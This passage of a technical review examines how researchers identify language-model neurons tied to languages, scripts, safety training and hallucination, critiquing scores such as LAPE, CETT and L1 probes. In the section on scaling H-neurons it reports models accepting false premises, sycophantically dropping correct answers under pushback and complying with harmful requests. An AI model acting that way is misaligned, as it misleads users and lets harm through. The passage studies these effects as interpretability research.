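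In a further test, they left only the top 2% of neurons free to vary in the upper nine of RoBERTa's 12 layers and fixed the others at their baselines. After prompt tuning, the reduced model classified film-review sentences with 89.3% accuracy, a drop of 2.5 points. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy dropped by 6.8 points. Attention and the lower layers still worked normally, so the 2% did not perform the tasks alone. All these experiments used RoBERTa on English classification tasks, which, unlike open-ended behaviours such as refusal, have a short list of labels to predict.

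### Contrasting two models

Chen and colleagues contrasted two models instead of two sets of texts. They took a model trained to follow instructions and trained it further on people's preferences for harmless answers. This further training only rescaled the activations, without changing the original weights, so each neuron kept its write vector and could be compared directly across the two models.

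One model writes an answer to each prompt, and both models then process the same prompt and answer. The change score of neuron j is the root mean square of the difference between its activations in the two models:

S_j = √(sum of (z_j in model 1 − z_j in model 2)² over all answer tokens ÷ number of answer tokens)

If a neuron's activations differ between the two models by 1, −1 and 2 at three tokens, its score is √(6/3), or about 1.41. Squaring stops the positive and negative differences from cancelling. Because both models process the same text, the score does not just reflect differences in the words they would have generated.

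Chen and colleagues tested the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons, which made up 2.9% to 5.7% of all neurons in the three models they studied. They ran the safety-trained model and the less safe one in parallel. At each step, they copied these neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the less safe one, let it produce one token, and added the token to the text that both models read next. With the copied activations, the less safe models reached over 90% of the safety-trained models' safety scores on the main set of risky prompts. This recovered nearly all of the gain from safety training for LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and about 81% for Gemma. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons, with the same number from each layer as in the original set, had no effect.

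The recovery was smaller on some other prompts. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, copying the activations recovered 81% of the gain for LLaMA-2, 82% for Mistral and 71% for Gemma, based on the scores Chen and colleagues report. The effect still carried over to prompts they had not used to select the neurons. LLaMA-2 also predicted ordinary text as well with the copied activations as it had before.

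The change score includes everything that the safety training altered, such as a more cautious tone. Chen and colleagues found that the neurons most important for safety overlapped considerably with those most important for helpfulness. The experiment supports the claim that supplying these neurons' activations to a less safe model makes it much safer, but it does not establish that the safety-trained model needs these neurons.

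### Language activation probability entropy

Languages are a convenient subject for this kind of search, because labelled text is plentiful and researchers can compare many languages at once. Tang and colleagues introduced the most widely used score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of several languages through a base model. For every neuron j and language k, they computed the firing rate:

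p_jk = share of tokens in language k at which neuron j is active

In a gated model, they count a neuron as active when the output of its activation function, act(g_j · x), is above zero. This is only the gate half of the neuron's activation z_j. They next divide each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates over all L languages, so that the results add up to one, and compute the entropy of these shares:

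q_jk = p_jk / (p_j1 + p_j2 + … + p_jL)

LAPE_j = −(q_j1 ln q_j1 + q_j2 ln q_j2 + … + q_jL ln q_jL)

Entropy is low when one language accounts for most of the firing and highest when all the rates are equal. For example, a neuron might have firing rates of 0.60 in Hindi, 0.03 in French, 0.02 in Spanish and 0.01 in English. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.66, gives shares of 0.909, 0.045, 0.030 and 0.015, and an entropy of about 0.40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Four equal rates would give ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

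If every rate were a hundred times smaller, the neuron would be active on only 0.6% of Hindi tokens, but the shares, and therefore the entropy, would be the same. Tang and colleagues therefore used two thresholds. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and assigned a neuron to a language only if its firing rate there exceeded the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. In the largest LLaMA-2 this cutoff was 0.515, so the neuron with a rate of 0.60 would pass, but not the one with a rate of 0.006. A neuron can be assigned to more than one language.

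*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the score also depends on which languages are compared. If the researcher adds Urdu and the neuron's rate there is 0.55, its entropy rises from 0.40 to about 0.91. The neuron may then no longer count as language-specific, although the neuron itself has not changed.

Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons across seven languages in the largest LLaMA-2 model, mostly in the first few and last few layers. Spanish had 6,154 and English only 836. The researchers suggest that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the training data.

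LAPE counts only how often a neuron's activation is positive, which may explain part of this gap. A neuron that is usually negative for English and near zero for other languages could distinguish English well, but LAPE ignores how negative it is. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full distributions of activations and selects neurons whose distribution for one language, or a small group of languages, overlaps little with the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations of LAPE's English neurons with their averages in other languages did no measurable harm to English. Doing the same to the new method's English neurons raised the loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by more than three quarters.

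The paper's headline figure, 4.9 times more damage per neuron than LAPE, is partly due to the new method selecting fewer neurons (2,972 against 4,587). When both methods selected the same number, the new one was still four to eight times better at concentrating the damage on the intended languages. *CRANE* (2026) also holds the number of masked neurons fixed and measures whether performance drops more in the target language than in the others.

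### Switching language neurons off

When Tang and colleagues switched off one language's neurons by setting them to zero, the model's performance usually dropped most in that language, but it also dropped in related languages. Switching off the French neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 lowered the average grade GPT-4 gave its French answers from 4.19 to 2.50. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered it almost as much, to 2.57. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, and switching off either language's neurons harmed performance in the other.

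The distribution-based method found the same link in a newer model. Altering the neurons it assigned to Chinese alone had almost no effect on Chinese, but altering 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese text and 0.92 on Japanese. A search for neurons specific to one language would have missed most of what the model uses for Chinese.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied a modified LAPE to features learned by sparse autoencoders. In Llama 3.2 1B, suppressing these features made the model worse at the target language and affected other languages less than suppressing language-specific neurons did. They also tested how well a text's language could be identified by counting which language's neurons or features were active on it. In Llama, the features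 did nearly as well as fastText, a standard classifier, while the neurons did poorly. In the Gemma 2 models, both were broadly comparable to fastText.

### What amplification can and cannot do

Amplifying language-specific neurons is an effective way to change the language of a reply. Models sometimes answer in the wrong language, and LLaMA-2 answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time. This rose to 99% after Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the Indonesian neurons to their average on Indonesian text. Answer quality improved in five of the six languages they tested and fell slightly in Vietnamese.

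Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, selected neurons for 18 languages and tested steering in 15 of them, with an average success rate of over 90%. Their measure is lenient because it counts a success whenever amplification makes the target-language answer more likely relative to the source-language answer, even if the model would still answer in the source language. Their translation results are more informative. They asked models to translate from English, either naming the target language or saying only "the target language", and graded the translations with BLEU, which scores word overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. The scores below are for SeaLLMs-v3 7B, a model aimed at South-East Asian languages.

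| Target language | Language not named: before → after amplification | Language named: before → after amplification |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.3 → 25.0 | 30.5 → 29.1 |
| Indonesian | 0.5 → 26.9 | 30.0 → 30.6 |
| Turkish | 0.4 → 21.8 | 26.7 → 27.6 |
| Swahili | 0.4 → 2.0 | 3.1 → 3.0 |

Amplifying a language's neurons gives the model information about which language to use, so it adds little when the prompt already names the language. It also does not give the model a command of Swahili that it lacks. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, amplifying the neurons of the language in use changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and test. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered average accuracy in almost every case, by up to 7.2 points.

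Mondal and colleagues tested for transfer, where skill learned in one language improves performance in another. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then tested them in other languages while setting the test language's neurons to values typical of that language. On XNLI, a multilingual version of the sentence-comparison task, this raised Llama's accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu, but lowered it from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. On questions about a Chinese passage, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10%. Training only the language-specific neurons did not help either, and worked about as well as training random ones.

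Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, were more successful. They added the average activation for a language to a neuron's activation, rather than replacing the activation with that average. If a neuron's activations at three tokens are 1, 5 and 3, adding an average of 3 gives 4, 8 and 6, which keeps the differences between tokens, whereas replacing them gives 3, 3 and 3. They reported modest gains or neutral effects for most pairs of languages, most consistently in translation and question answering. They also tested more languages and did no training on the tasks, so the method of intervention may not be the only reason their results differ from Mondal's.

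Gurgurov and colleagues also tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer six simple questions in a chosen language, across 21 languages. They used the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores. Adding the target language's average activations worked in 43% of cases, and also silencing the input language's neurons raised this to 55%. With the input language silenced, replacing activations instead of adding to them worked in 43% of cases, and adding the difference between the target language's averages and those of the other 20 languages worked in 51%. When they silenced the English neurons during English questions, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian, but some replies stayed in English.

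Setting a neuron to zero may also be a poor way to switch it off, because zero is an increase if the neuron's activation is normally negative. Mondal and colleagues found that zeroing language-specific neurons made the models much worse at predicting text but barely changed their accuracy on XNLI. Worse text prediction in a language therefore does not show that the model has lost the ability to do tasks in that language.

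### Language or script

Several of these results could reflect differences in writing system rather than language. When Tang and colleagues silenced the neurons for Simplified Chinese, LLaMA-2 answered one question in a mixture of English and Traditional Chinese characters, so it had not lost Chinese altogether. Chinese and Japanese, which share many neurons, also share many characters. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 781 neurons for Hindi and 681 for Chinese but only 298 for Spanish, and little overlap between the neurons for languages with Latin scripts and those for languages with non-Latin scripts.

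On ordinary text, LAPE cannot tell whether a neuron responds to a language or to its script. If Hindi is the only language in the comparison that uses the Devanagari script, a neuron that responds to Devanagari letters and one that responds to Hindi in any form will have similar firing rates and scores. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (April 2026), Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues separated these explanations by changing the text in two ways. They converted sentences from non-Latin scripts into Latin letters, keeping the words and their order. Separately, they shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the script but destroys much of the grammar. They ran LAPE on each version and compared the selected neurons with those from the original text.

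They measured the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two sets of 100 neurons with 40 in common have an overlap of 40/160, or 0.25. For romanised text, the overlap with the original script was typically below 0.3. Even removing accents and other marks from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set. For shuffled text, the overlap was moderate to high, and often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. Most of the neurons that LAPE assigns to a non-Latin language therefore seem to depend on its written form.

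Romanised text is also rarer in training data and breaks into different tokens, so a model might fail to recognise the language. But Verma and colleagues found the same separation in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which translate romanised text reasonably well. The romanised versions also did not activate the English neurons, which might have happened if the model treated all text in Latin letters alike.

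They then altered the neurons and compared the effects with those of altering matched random neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the Hindi neurons that LAPE had selected from both normal and shuffled text increased perplexity on Hindi (e raised to the loss, so higher is worse) to 2.79 times its normal level, compared with 1.06 times for random neurons. Zeroing neurons selected only from normal text had little effect, at 1.08 times. This suggests that the model relies more on neurons that do not depend on word order.

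Verma and colleagues' romanisation results do not fit well with their conclusion that the neurons which stay the same when the surface of the text changes matter most for generation. Replacing the activations of neurons shared by both scripts with averages from the other language changed perplexity by only about 5%. Doing the same to the neurons found only in native-script Hindi made the small model switch to fluent English, and raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity to 7.74 times its normal level. Neurons tied to a script can therefore strongly influence which language the model writes, so the script confound is a stronger objection to calling these neurons "language-specific" than to the claim that they control the output language.

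Separate neurons for each script do not rule out shared processing elsewhere in the model. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) presents evidence that models may pass through an internal representation close to the romanised form before they write in another script. It also points to languages that people write in more than one script, such as Serbian, which uses Cyrillic and Latin letters. Natural text in these languages would allow a fairer test than automatic romanisation, because the model would have seen both forms in training.

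## Selecting neurons with a sparse classifier, with hallucination as the example

Scoring neurons one at a time is a poor way to produce a short list. If ten neurons carry the same information, all ten get the same high score and take the first ten places, pushing out a neuron with weaker but different information. Sparse probing avoids this by fitting one classifier to all the neurons together and forcing it to use only a few. Gao and colleagues selected their H-neurons this way.

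### How a penalty shortens the list

A probe on every neuron has far more weights than examples. A logistic regression could classify all the examples correctly in endlessly many ways, most of which would fail on new ones. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights. With an L1 penalty, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

−Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)] + λ (|θ_1| + |θ_2| + … + |θ_D|)

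Here y_i is 1 if example i shows the behaviour and 0 if not, p_i is the probability the probe assigns to the behaviour, and D is the number of neurons. The first term measures the probe's errors, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of weight. Many programs use the inverse, C = 1/λ, so a low C means a strong penalty.

The L1 penalty leaves most weights at exactly zero because it adds λ per unit of weight, even when the weight is tiny. Suppose λ is 1, and giving a neuron a weight of 0.1 would reduce the error term by 0.06. The penalty would rise by 0.1, so the weight stays at zero. An L2 penalty adds λ times the square of the weight, which is only 0.01 here, so the neuron would get a small weight. A probe with an L2 penalty therefore uses nearly every neuron, while one with an L1 penalty uses only neurons that improve the prediction enough, given the others already in use.

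An earlier method fixes the number of neurons directly. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons from one layer. They looked for more than 100 features of text, such as its language or the occupation of a person it mentions, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Trying every combination of neurons soon becomes impractical as k grows, since a layer of 10,240 neurons contains about 179 billion sets of three. They therefore used difference in means to shortlist neurons, then either ran an exact search, for small k, or repeatedly refitted the probe while dropping the neurons with the smallest weights.

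The choice of negative examples strongly affects which neurons such a probe selects. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if the positives are names of politicians and the negatives are random words, the probe may select a neuron that responds to any person. If the negatives are the names of other people, it may select one that responds to anything political. The kind of error a probe makes can help show what a neuron responds to. For example, a neuron that responds only to French nouns raises few false alarms as a detector of French, but it misses most French words.

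### Always right and always wrong

Gao and colleagues took short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA, a large dataset, and had each model answer every question ten times with random sampling. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words in each answer that carried the factual claim, such as "Canberra" in "The capital is Canberra". Gao and colleagues found that training on these answer tokens gave a more accurate detector than training on the whole answer.

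The filter removes answers that were right or wrong by luck. It also means that the true and false answers come from different questions. The questions a model always gets right are probably about better-known people and places. The two groups of answers may therefore differ in how familiar the subject is, as well as in whether the answer is true.

### Measuring a neuron's contribution

Since the size of a neuron's contribution also depends on its write vector, Gao and colleagues compared the length of what the neuron writes with the length of the feed-forward block's whole output, h:

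CETT_j = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖h‖ = |z_j| × ‖w_j‖ / ‖h‖

If a neuron has an activation of −5.3 and a write vector of length 0.4, its contribution has length 2.12. If the block's output has length 20, the neuron's CETT is 2.12/20, or about 0.11. For each answer, the method averaged this number over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens.

The name stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", which doesn't suit a measure of a single neuron. Zhang, Song and colleagues introduced the measure in *ReLU² Wins* (2024) to find how many neurons a model can skip to save computation. They added up all the neuron outputs below a certain size and divided the length of the sum by the length of the block's whole output. In LLaMA-2 7B, skipping about 70% of the neurons gave a ratio of 0.2 and lowered benchmark performance by only about 1%. Gao and colleagues applied the same ratio to one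 neuron at a time.

A neuron's CETT can exceed 1, so it is not a fraction in the usual sense, although the paper describes it as the fraction of the information flow that comes from the neuron. For example, if two neurons write vectors of length 3 and 2 in opposite directions and nothing else is active, the output has length 1 and the CETT values are 3 and 2. A neuron's CETT can also double without any change in the neuron if the length of the block's output halves.

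A more serious problem is that CETT does not measure direction. A neuron with an activation of +5 on every true answer and −5 on every false one has the same CETT on both (if the block's output is equally long), so the probe cannot use it, although the activation alone would separate the answers perfectly. As the OLMo neuron linked to "again" showed, the two signs can go with different words. A neuron with a high CETT on false answers may be pushing the model towards the false answer, against it, or towards something unrelated. Gao and colleagues call CETT a measure of "causal efficacy", but it depends only on the neuron's own layer, so it does not show whether later layers use the neuron's output.

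The choice of measure may matter little for detection. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that CETT and a simpler activation measure nearly always gave AUROCs within 0.003 of each other on medical questions. The missing direction matters more when researchers scale the neurons, because doubling the activation of a neuron that opposes the false answer should make that answer less likely.

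### Labels and the strength of the penalty

Two averages for each of the 2,000 answers make 4,000 training examples. Only the answer tokens of false answers count as positive. The answer tokens of true answers and the remaining tokens of all answers count as negative, so there are 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives. (The label formula printed in the paper gives true answers the label 1, but the text around it and the instructions for the published code describe the version given here.)

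The extra negatives should exclude neurons that are active throughout an answer, but they also favour neurons that simply respond to answer tokens. Suppose a neuron's CETT is high on every answer token and low everywhere else. Each positive example then scores above 2,000 of the negatives and ties with the other 1,000. This gives an AUROC of about 0.83 on the training labels, even though the neuron's CETT does not distinguish true answers from false ones. Some H-neurons may be like this, but they cannot explain the probe's success in the detection tests, which use only answer tokens.

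In the notes to their code, Gao and colleagues recommend leaving out the extra negatives if the goal is only to detect false answers as accurately as possible. They also report that a probe trained with an L2 penalty is typically 1% to 3% more accurate than one trained with L1. But L1 makes the probe sparse, which leaves a short list of neurons to study.

The value of C determines how short the list is. Gao and colleagues tried several values and chose the one that gave the highest sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's score on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The following figures are invented to show how this works.

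| Neurons selected | Detection accuracy | TriviaQA score under suppression | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 | 70 | 144 |
| 40 | 77 | 69 | 146 |
| 400 | 79 | 62 | 141 |

The rule selects 40 neurons, although 400 would detect false answers better. The finding that H-neurons make up less than 0.1% of a model's neurons therefore partly results from this compromise, and it doesn't show how many neurons are involved in hallucination.

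The tuning also limits what researchers can conclude from suppressing H-neurons. If the model still answers trivia questions well without them, that is weak evidence that they are specific to hallucination, because Gao and colleagues selected them partly for this property. Their later tests of compliance mostly used other benchmarks, although the test of whether a model gives in to a user's pushback included TriviaQA questions.

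### How well the neurons detect false answers

To test the probes, Gao and colleagues sampled one answer to each new question, kept equal numbers of true and false answers, and trained a second probe on the same number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison. They used TriviaQA, NQ-Open (general questions with answers from Wikipedia), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and a set of questions about things that do not exist, such as the maker of an invented medicine. Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent with random neurons and then with H-neurons.

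| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7 → 78.4 | 56.1 → 71.5 | 59.4 → 75.5 | 80.9 → 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 61.1 → 81.0 | 56.8 → 71.3 | 52.8 → 69.5 | 57.4 → 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 → 76.9 | 59.7 → 70.7 | 56.0 → 71.0 | 56.9 → 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 → 83.6 | 58.5 → 68.6 | 61.8 → 72.0 | 58.2 → 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 → 70.1 | 53.0 → 63.3 | 52.9 → 66.0 | 50.6 → 43.1 |
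| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 → 82.7 | 58.9 → 67.2 | 66.9 → 74.3 | 69.6 → 96.7 |

H-neurons did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, by 14 to 20 points on TriviaQA. Average accuracy across the six models fell from 78.8% on TriviaQA to 71.4% on BioASQ and 68.8% on NQ-Open, so much of the signal carried over to questions from other sources. However, all of these are short factual questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) included subjects such as law and computer code, and found that probes trained on one subject did much worse on the others.

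The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where the H-neurons reached 43.1% accuracy, below both the random neurons and chance. Because the probe uses a fixed cutoff, its probabilities may have been too high or too low for invented names. The neurons could also have ranked the answers in the wrong order. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, but an AUROC would. Llama-3.1-8B also had one of the smallest sets, roughly nine neurons out of 458,752, compared with about 160 in Mistral-7B, which has the same total. With so small a set, few other neurons can compensate for any that respond misleadingly to invented names.

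The high scores on invented entities also need careful interpretation. Questions about these entities have no true answer, so the only faithful response is to decline, and a probe could score well just by distinguishing answers from refusals. In Mistral-7B, even a probe on random neurons reached 80.9%.

Random neurons are also a weak baseline, because almost any method that selects neurons using the labels should beat a selection that ignores them. But at most a few dozen neurons, drawn at random from the about 2.3 million in Llama-3.3-70B, detected false trivia answers with 68.4% accuracy, so information about whether an answer is false must be available in many places in the model. Vankadaru and colleagues likewise found that a few hundred random neurons detected false medical answers about as well as selected ones.

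### Why L1 selection is arbitrary among similar neurons

When many neurons carry the same information, an L1 penalty gives no good reason to prefer one over another. Take two neurons whose measurements are identical on every example, x_1 = x_2 = x. Their combined contribution to the probe's score is

θ_1 x_1 + θ_2 x_2 = (θ_1 + θ_2) x

The probe's errors therefore depend only on the sum of the two weights, s = θ_1 + θ_2. If both weights have the same sign (or one of them is zero), the L1 penalty also depends only on the sum:

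|θ_1| + |θ_2| = |s|

Every such split of s gives the same errors and the same penalty. Opposite signs cost more, since weights of 3 and −1 add up to 2 but have a penalty of 4λ. For the L2 penalty, a little algebra gives

θ_1² + θ_2² = ½ s² + ½ (θ_1 − θ_2)²

The last term is zero only if the two weights are equal, so an L2 penalty always shares the weight equally. With s = 2 and λ = 1, the penalties are:

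| θ_1 | θ_2 | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Zou and Hastie (2005) proved this result for linear regression in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. The same reasoning holds for logistic regression, because its errors also depend only on the sum of the two weights. If an algorithm returns the weights 2 and 0, only the first neuron is on the list, although nothing in the data distinguishes the two.

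Real neurons are rarely identical, but many are strongly correlated. The L1 solution is then usually unique, but it can depend on tiny differences that may change with the next sample of questions. It also depends on the scale of the measurements. If two neurons follow the same pattern but the CETT of the second is always one tenth as large, the second needs ten times the weight to make the same contribution, so its penalty is ten times as large. L1 will therefore select the first unless the researcher rescales the measurements beforehand.

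Zou and Hastie also note that in regression with more variables than observations, an L1 penalty can select at most as many variables as there are observations. They had in mind genetic data with thousands of genes and often fewer than 100 samples, where genes on the same biological pathway tend to vary together. Their elastic net combines an L1 penalty, which still sets many weights to zero, with an L2 penalty, which tends to keep or drop correlated variables as a group. If two standardised variables have a correlation of ρ and weights of the same sign, the difference between their weights is at most proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)). This square root is 0.77 for a correlation of 0.7, 0.2 for 0.98 and zero for identical variables.

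Choosing one of two interchangeable neurons over the other doesn't affect a detector, but it matters a great deal for a claim that hallucination is located in the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma 3 4B had close correlates outside the selected set. An L1 probe's list of neurons doesn't show whether each one is unique or has a hundred near-copies.

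### Scaling the neurons up and down

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of those with positive classifier weights by a factor α between 0, which switches them off, and 3 while the model was generating text. A single neuron contributes little to its layer's output, so its CETT grows almost in proportion to α. The model's behaviour need not change in proportion, because the later layers are nonlinear and the intervention scales all the selected neurons at once.

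Gao and colleagues expected the neurons to drive what they call over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. They measured it on four benchmarks:

- FalseQA asks questions with a false premise, for example about the feathers of cats. The compliance rate is the share of replies that accept the premise.
- FaithEval supplies a passage with a false claim and asks a question about it. The rate is the share of answers that follow the passage.
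- The sycophancy test replies to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The rate is the share of correct answers that the model then changes to wrong ones.
- The last benchmark measures how often the model complies with harmful requests.

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four benchmarks. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones, so compliance was about 9 and 7 percentage points higher, respectively, with the neurons' activations tripled than with the neurons switched off. However, on false premises and harmful requests, some models became less compliant at intermediate factors, and Gemma 3 4B gave in to pushback more often at first and then less often as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push the model into internal states it never encounters in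 normal use.

They compared H-neurons with random neurons for detection but report no such comparison for scaling, so some of the scaling effect could be general damage. Tripling the activations of any set of neurons might make a model less accurate, and a less accurate model would change more correct answers to wrong ones when challenged, even if it were no more sycophantic. Later studies that included random neurons measured effects on the answers themselves. Cavus and colleagues found a small effect beyond that of the random neurons, and Vankadaru and colleagues found no reliable one.

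FaithEval is also an odd measure of over-compliance, because the task is to answer from the passage and the benchmark counts answers that follow it as correct. A higher score could mean that the model is more gullible or that it is better at keeping to a given text.

The four benchmarks in the scaling experiments also don't measure how often a model gives false answers to ordinary questions, which is the behaviour Gao and colleagues used to select the neurons. The results offer some support for the claim that the neurons control compliance, but the claim that they control hallucination needs a separate test. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination without making the model less useful.

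### Whether the neurons predate instruction tuning

Gao and colleagues tested whether H-neurons exist before instruction tuning by applying the probes from the instruction-tuned models, without retraining, to the corresponding base models. If the neurons appeared only during instruction tuning, changing that stage might prevent them. The researchers ended each prompt with "Answer:" and stopped the base model at the end of the line, so that it gave short answers like those of the tuned model. The AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models.

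They then measured how much instruction tuning had changed each neuron's weights. For each neuron's up vector and write vector, they computed one minus the cosine similarity between the base and tuned versions, which is zero if the direction has not changed. They put the two numbers on a common scale, averaged them and ranked all the neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). Randomly chosen neurons would rank about 0.5 on average. In Mistral-Small, the H-neurons averaged about 0.97, among the least changed in the model. In the Gemma and Llama models, the average was above 0.58, which is statistically significant but may be only a slight tendency.

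The first result is stronger. It shows that the same neurons, with the same probe weights, already predict false answers before instruction tuning. The second is harder to interpret because the measurement leaves out the gate vector, which largely determines when a neuron is active. A neuron whose own weights stay the same can also behave differently after tuning if earlier layers change its input.

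Neither result shows that over-compliance begins in pre-training. Gao and colleagues tested compliance only in the tuned models, and it is unclear what compliance would mean in a base model, which does not reliably follow requests. The transfer would also occur if the neurons simply responded to unfamiliar names, since a model learns during pre-training which names are common.

### Over-compliance or missing knowledge

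That possibility is the main alternative to the over-compliance reading. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, not whether its answer is true. In one of their examples, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland. In another, it gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, which is false but draws on a strong association between Obama and the city.

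Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention from the subject's name to the last token of the prompt and measuring how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the probabilities moved further than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only about 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors.

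The unassociated errors were mostly about obscure subjects. They made up 94% of the answers about the least popular third of subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, compared with 34% for the most popular. A detector that responds to obscure names would therefore catch most false answers in such a collection but miss many errors about famous people.

Cheang and colleagues did not test H-neurons, but the same explanation is plausible because of how Gao and colleagues chose their examples. Questions that a model gets wrong all ten times probably include many about subjects on which it has little information. Missing knowledge could also explain some of the scaling results. If amplifying the neurons makes a model treat familiar subjects as unfamiliar, it might accept the false premise that cats have feathers, rely more on the passage in its prompt, and abandon a correct answer when a user objects.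 The effect on harmful requests fits the over-compliance explanation better, although without a random control it could also come from general damage to the model. The failure of Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities counts somewhat against the missing-knowledge explanation, since a detector of unfamiliar names should do especially well on invented ones.

A direct test would compare different replies to the same question. If a researcher samples many replies to a question about a person the model knows nothing about, the model will sometimes admit ignorance and sometimes invent an answer. The researcher could record the H-neurons' contributions at each token up to the point where the replies diverge. If these neurons reflect over-compliance, they should contribute more before an invented answer than before an admission of ignorance. If they reflect missing knowledge, they should contribute about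 equally, because the person is just as unfamiliar in both cases. Gao and colleagues' training data can't be used for this comparison, because the only wrong answers they kept were to questions the model never declined to answer.

Errors about famous people offer a second test. When a model says Obama was born in Chicago, it over-complies by giving the user a false answer, but it doesn't lack knowledge of Obama. If H-neurons respond to over-compliance, they should be as active on this error as on the one about Brenda Johnston. If they respond to missing knowledge, they should be about as active as when the model correctly names a city where Obama studied.

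## Ranking neurons by their estimated effect on the output

Activation scores measure when a neuron is active, and CETT measures how much it writes. Neither measures how the rest of the model uses the neuron's output. Suppose a model is about to name a capital city. One neuron has an activation of 8, and each unit of activation raises the right answer's logit by 0.01, so the neuron contributes 0.08. Another has an activation of 0.5, but each unit raises the logit by 2.0, so it contributes 1.0. Removing the first neuron would lower the answer's odds against any other token by a factor of about 1.08, while removing the second would lower them by a factor of about 2.7.

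A neuron's effect per unit of activation depends on both the length and the direction of its write vector. Later layers may not use that direction, but a small activation can have a large effect if the vector points straight towards the answer's token. Neurons in early layers act mostly through the layers above them, so their effect is hard to estimate from their own activations and weights.

### Active neurons that do little

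Dai and colleagues measured this gap in BERT by comparing their knowledge neurons, which they selected by estimated effect, with about four neurons per fact selected by activation alone. Zeroing the neurons selected by activation lowered the probability of the right answer by 1.47% on average, against 29% for the knowledge neurons. Doubling the neurons selected by activation lowered it by 1.27%, while doubling the knowledge neurons raised it by 31%. Many of the active neurons had little to do with the particular fact. Two facts of different kinds, such as a country's capital and a person's birthplace, shared an average of 1.92 neurons selected by activation but 0.09 selected by effect.

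Raw activation is the crudest activity score because it involves no comparison with other texts. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested a better score, difference in means, against two others, and distinguished information that a model encodes from information that it uses. They studied how multilingual BERT represents grammatical properties such as tense and gender. They ranked the 768 entries of each word's vector, which are dimensions of the residual stream and not hidden units of a feed-forward block, by their relevance to a property. One ranking used the difference in means, one used a linear probe, and one used a probe that models each entry with a bell curve.

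To find out which entries the model uses, they shifted the top-ranked ones towards their average for a different tense, gender or number. They then counted how often the model's prediction changed only in that respect, as when "makes" became "made". The probes' rankings usually predicted the property more accurately, but ranking by the difference in means usually changed the output more effectively. For Spanish number in the last layer, shifting 80 entries chosen by the difference in means produced the intended change in 40% of words. The figures were 23% with 150 entries for the linear probe's ranking and 16% with 140 entries for the other probe's.

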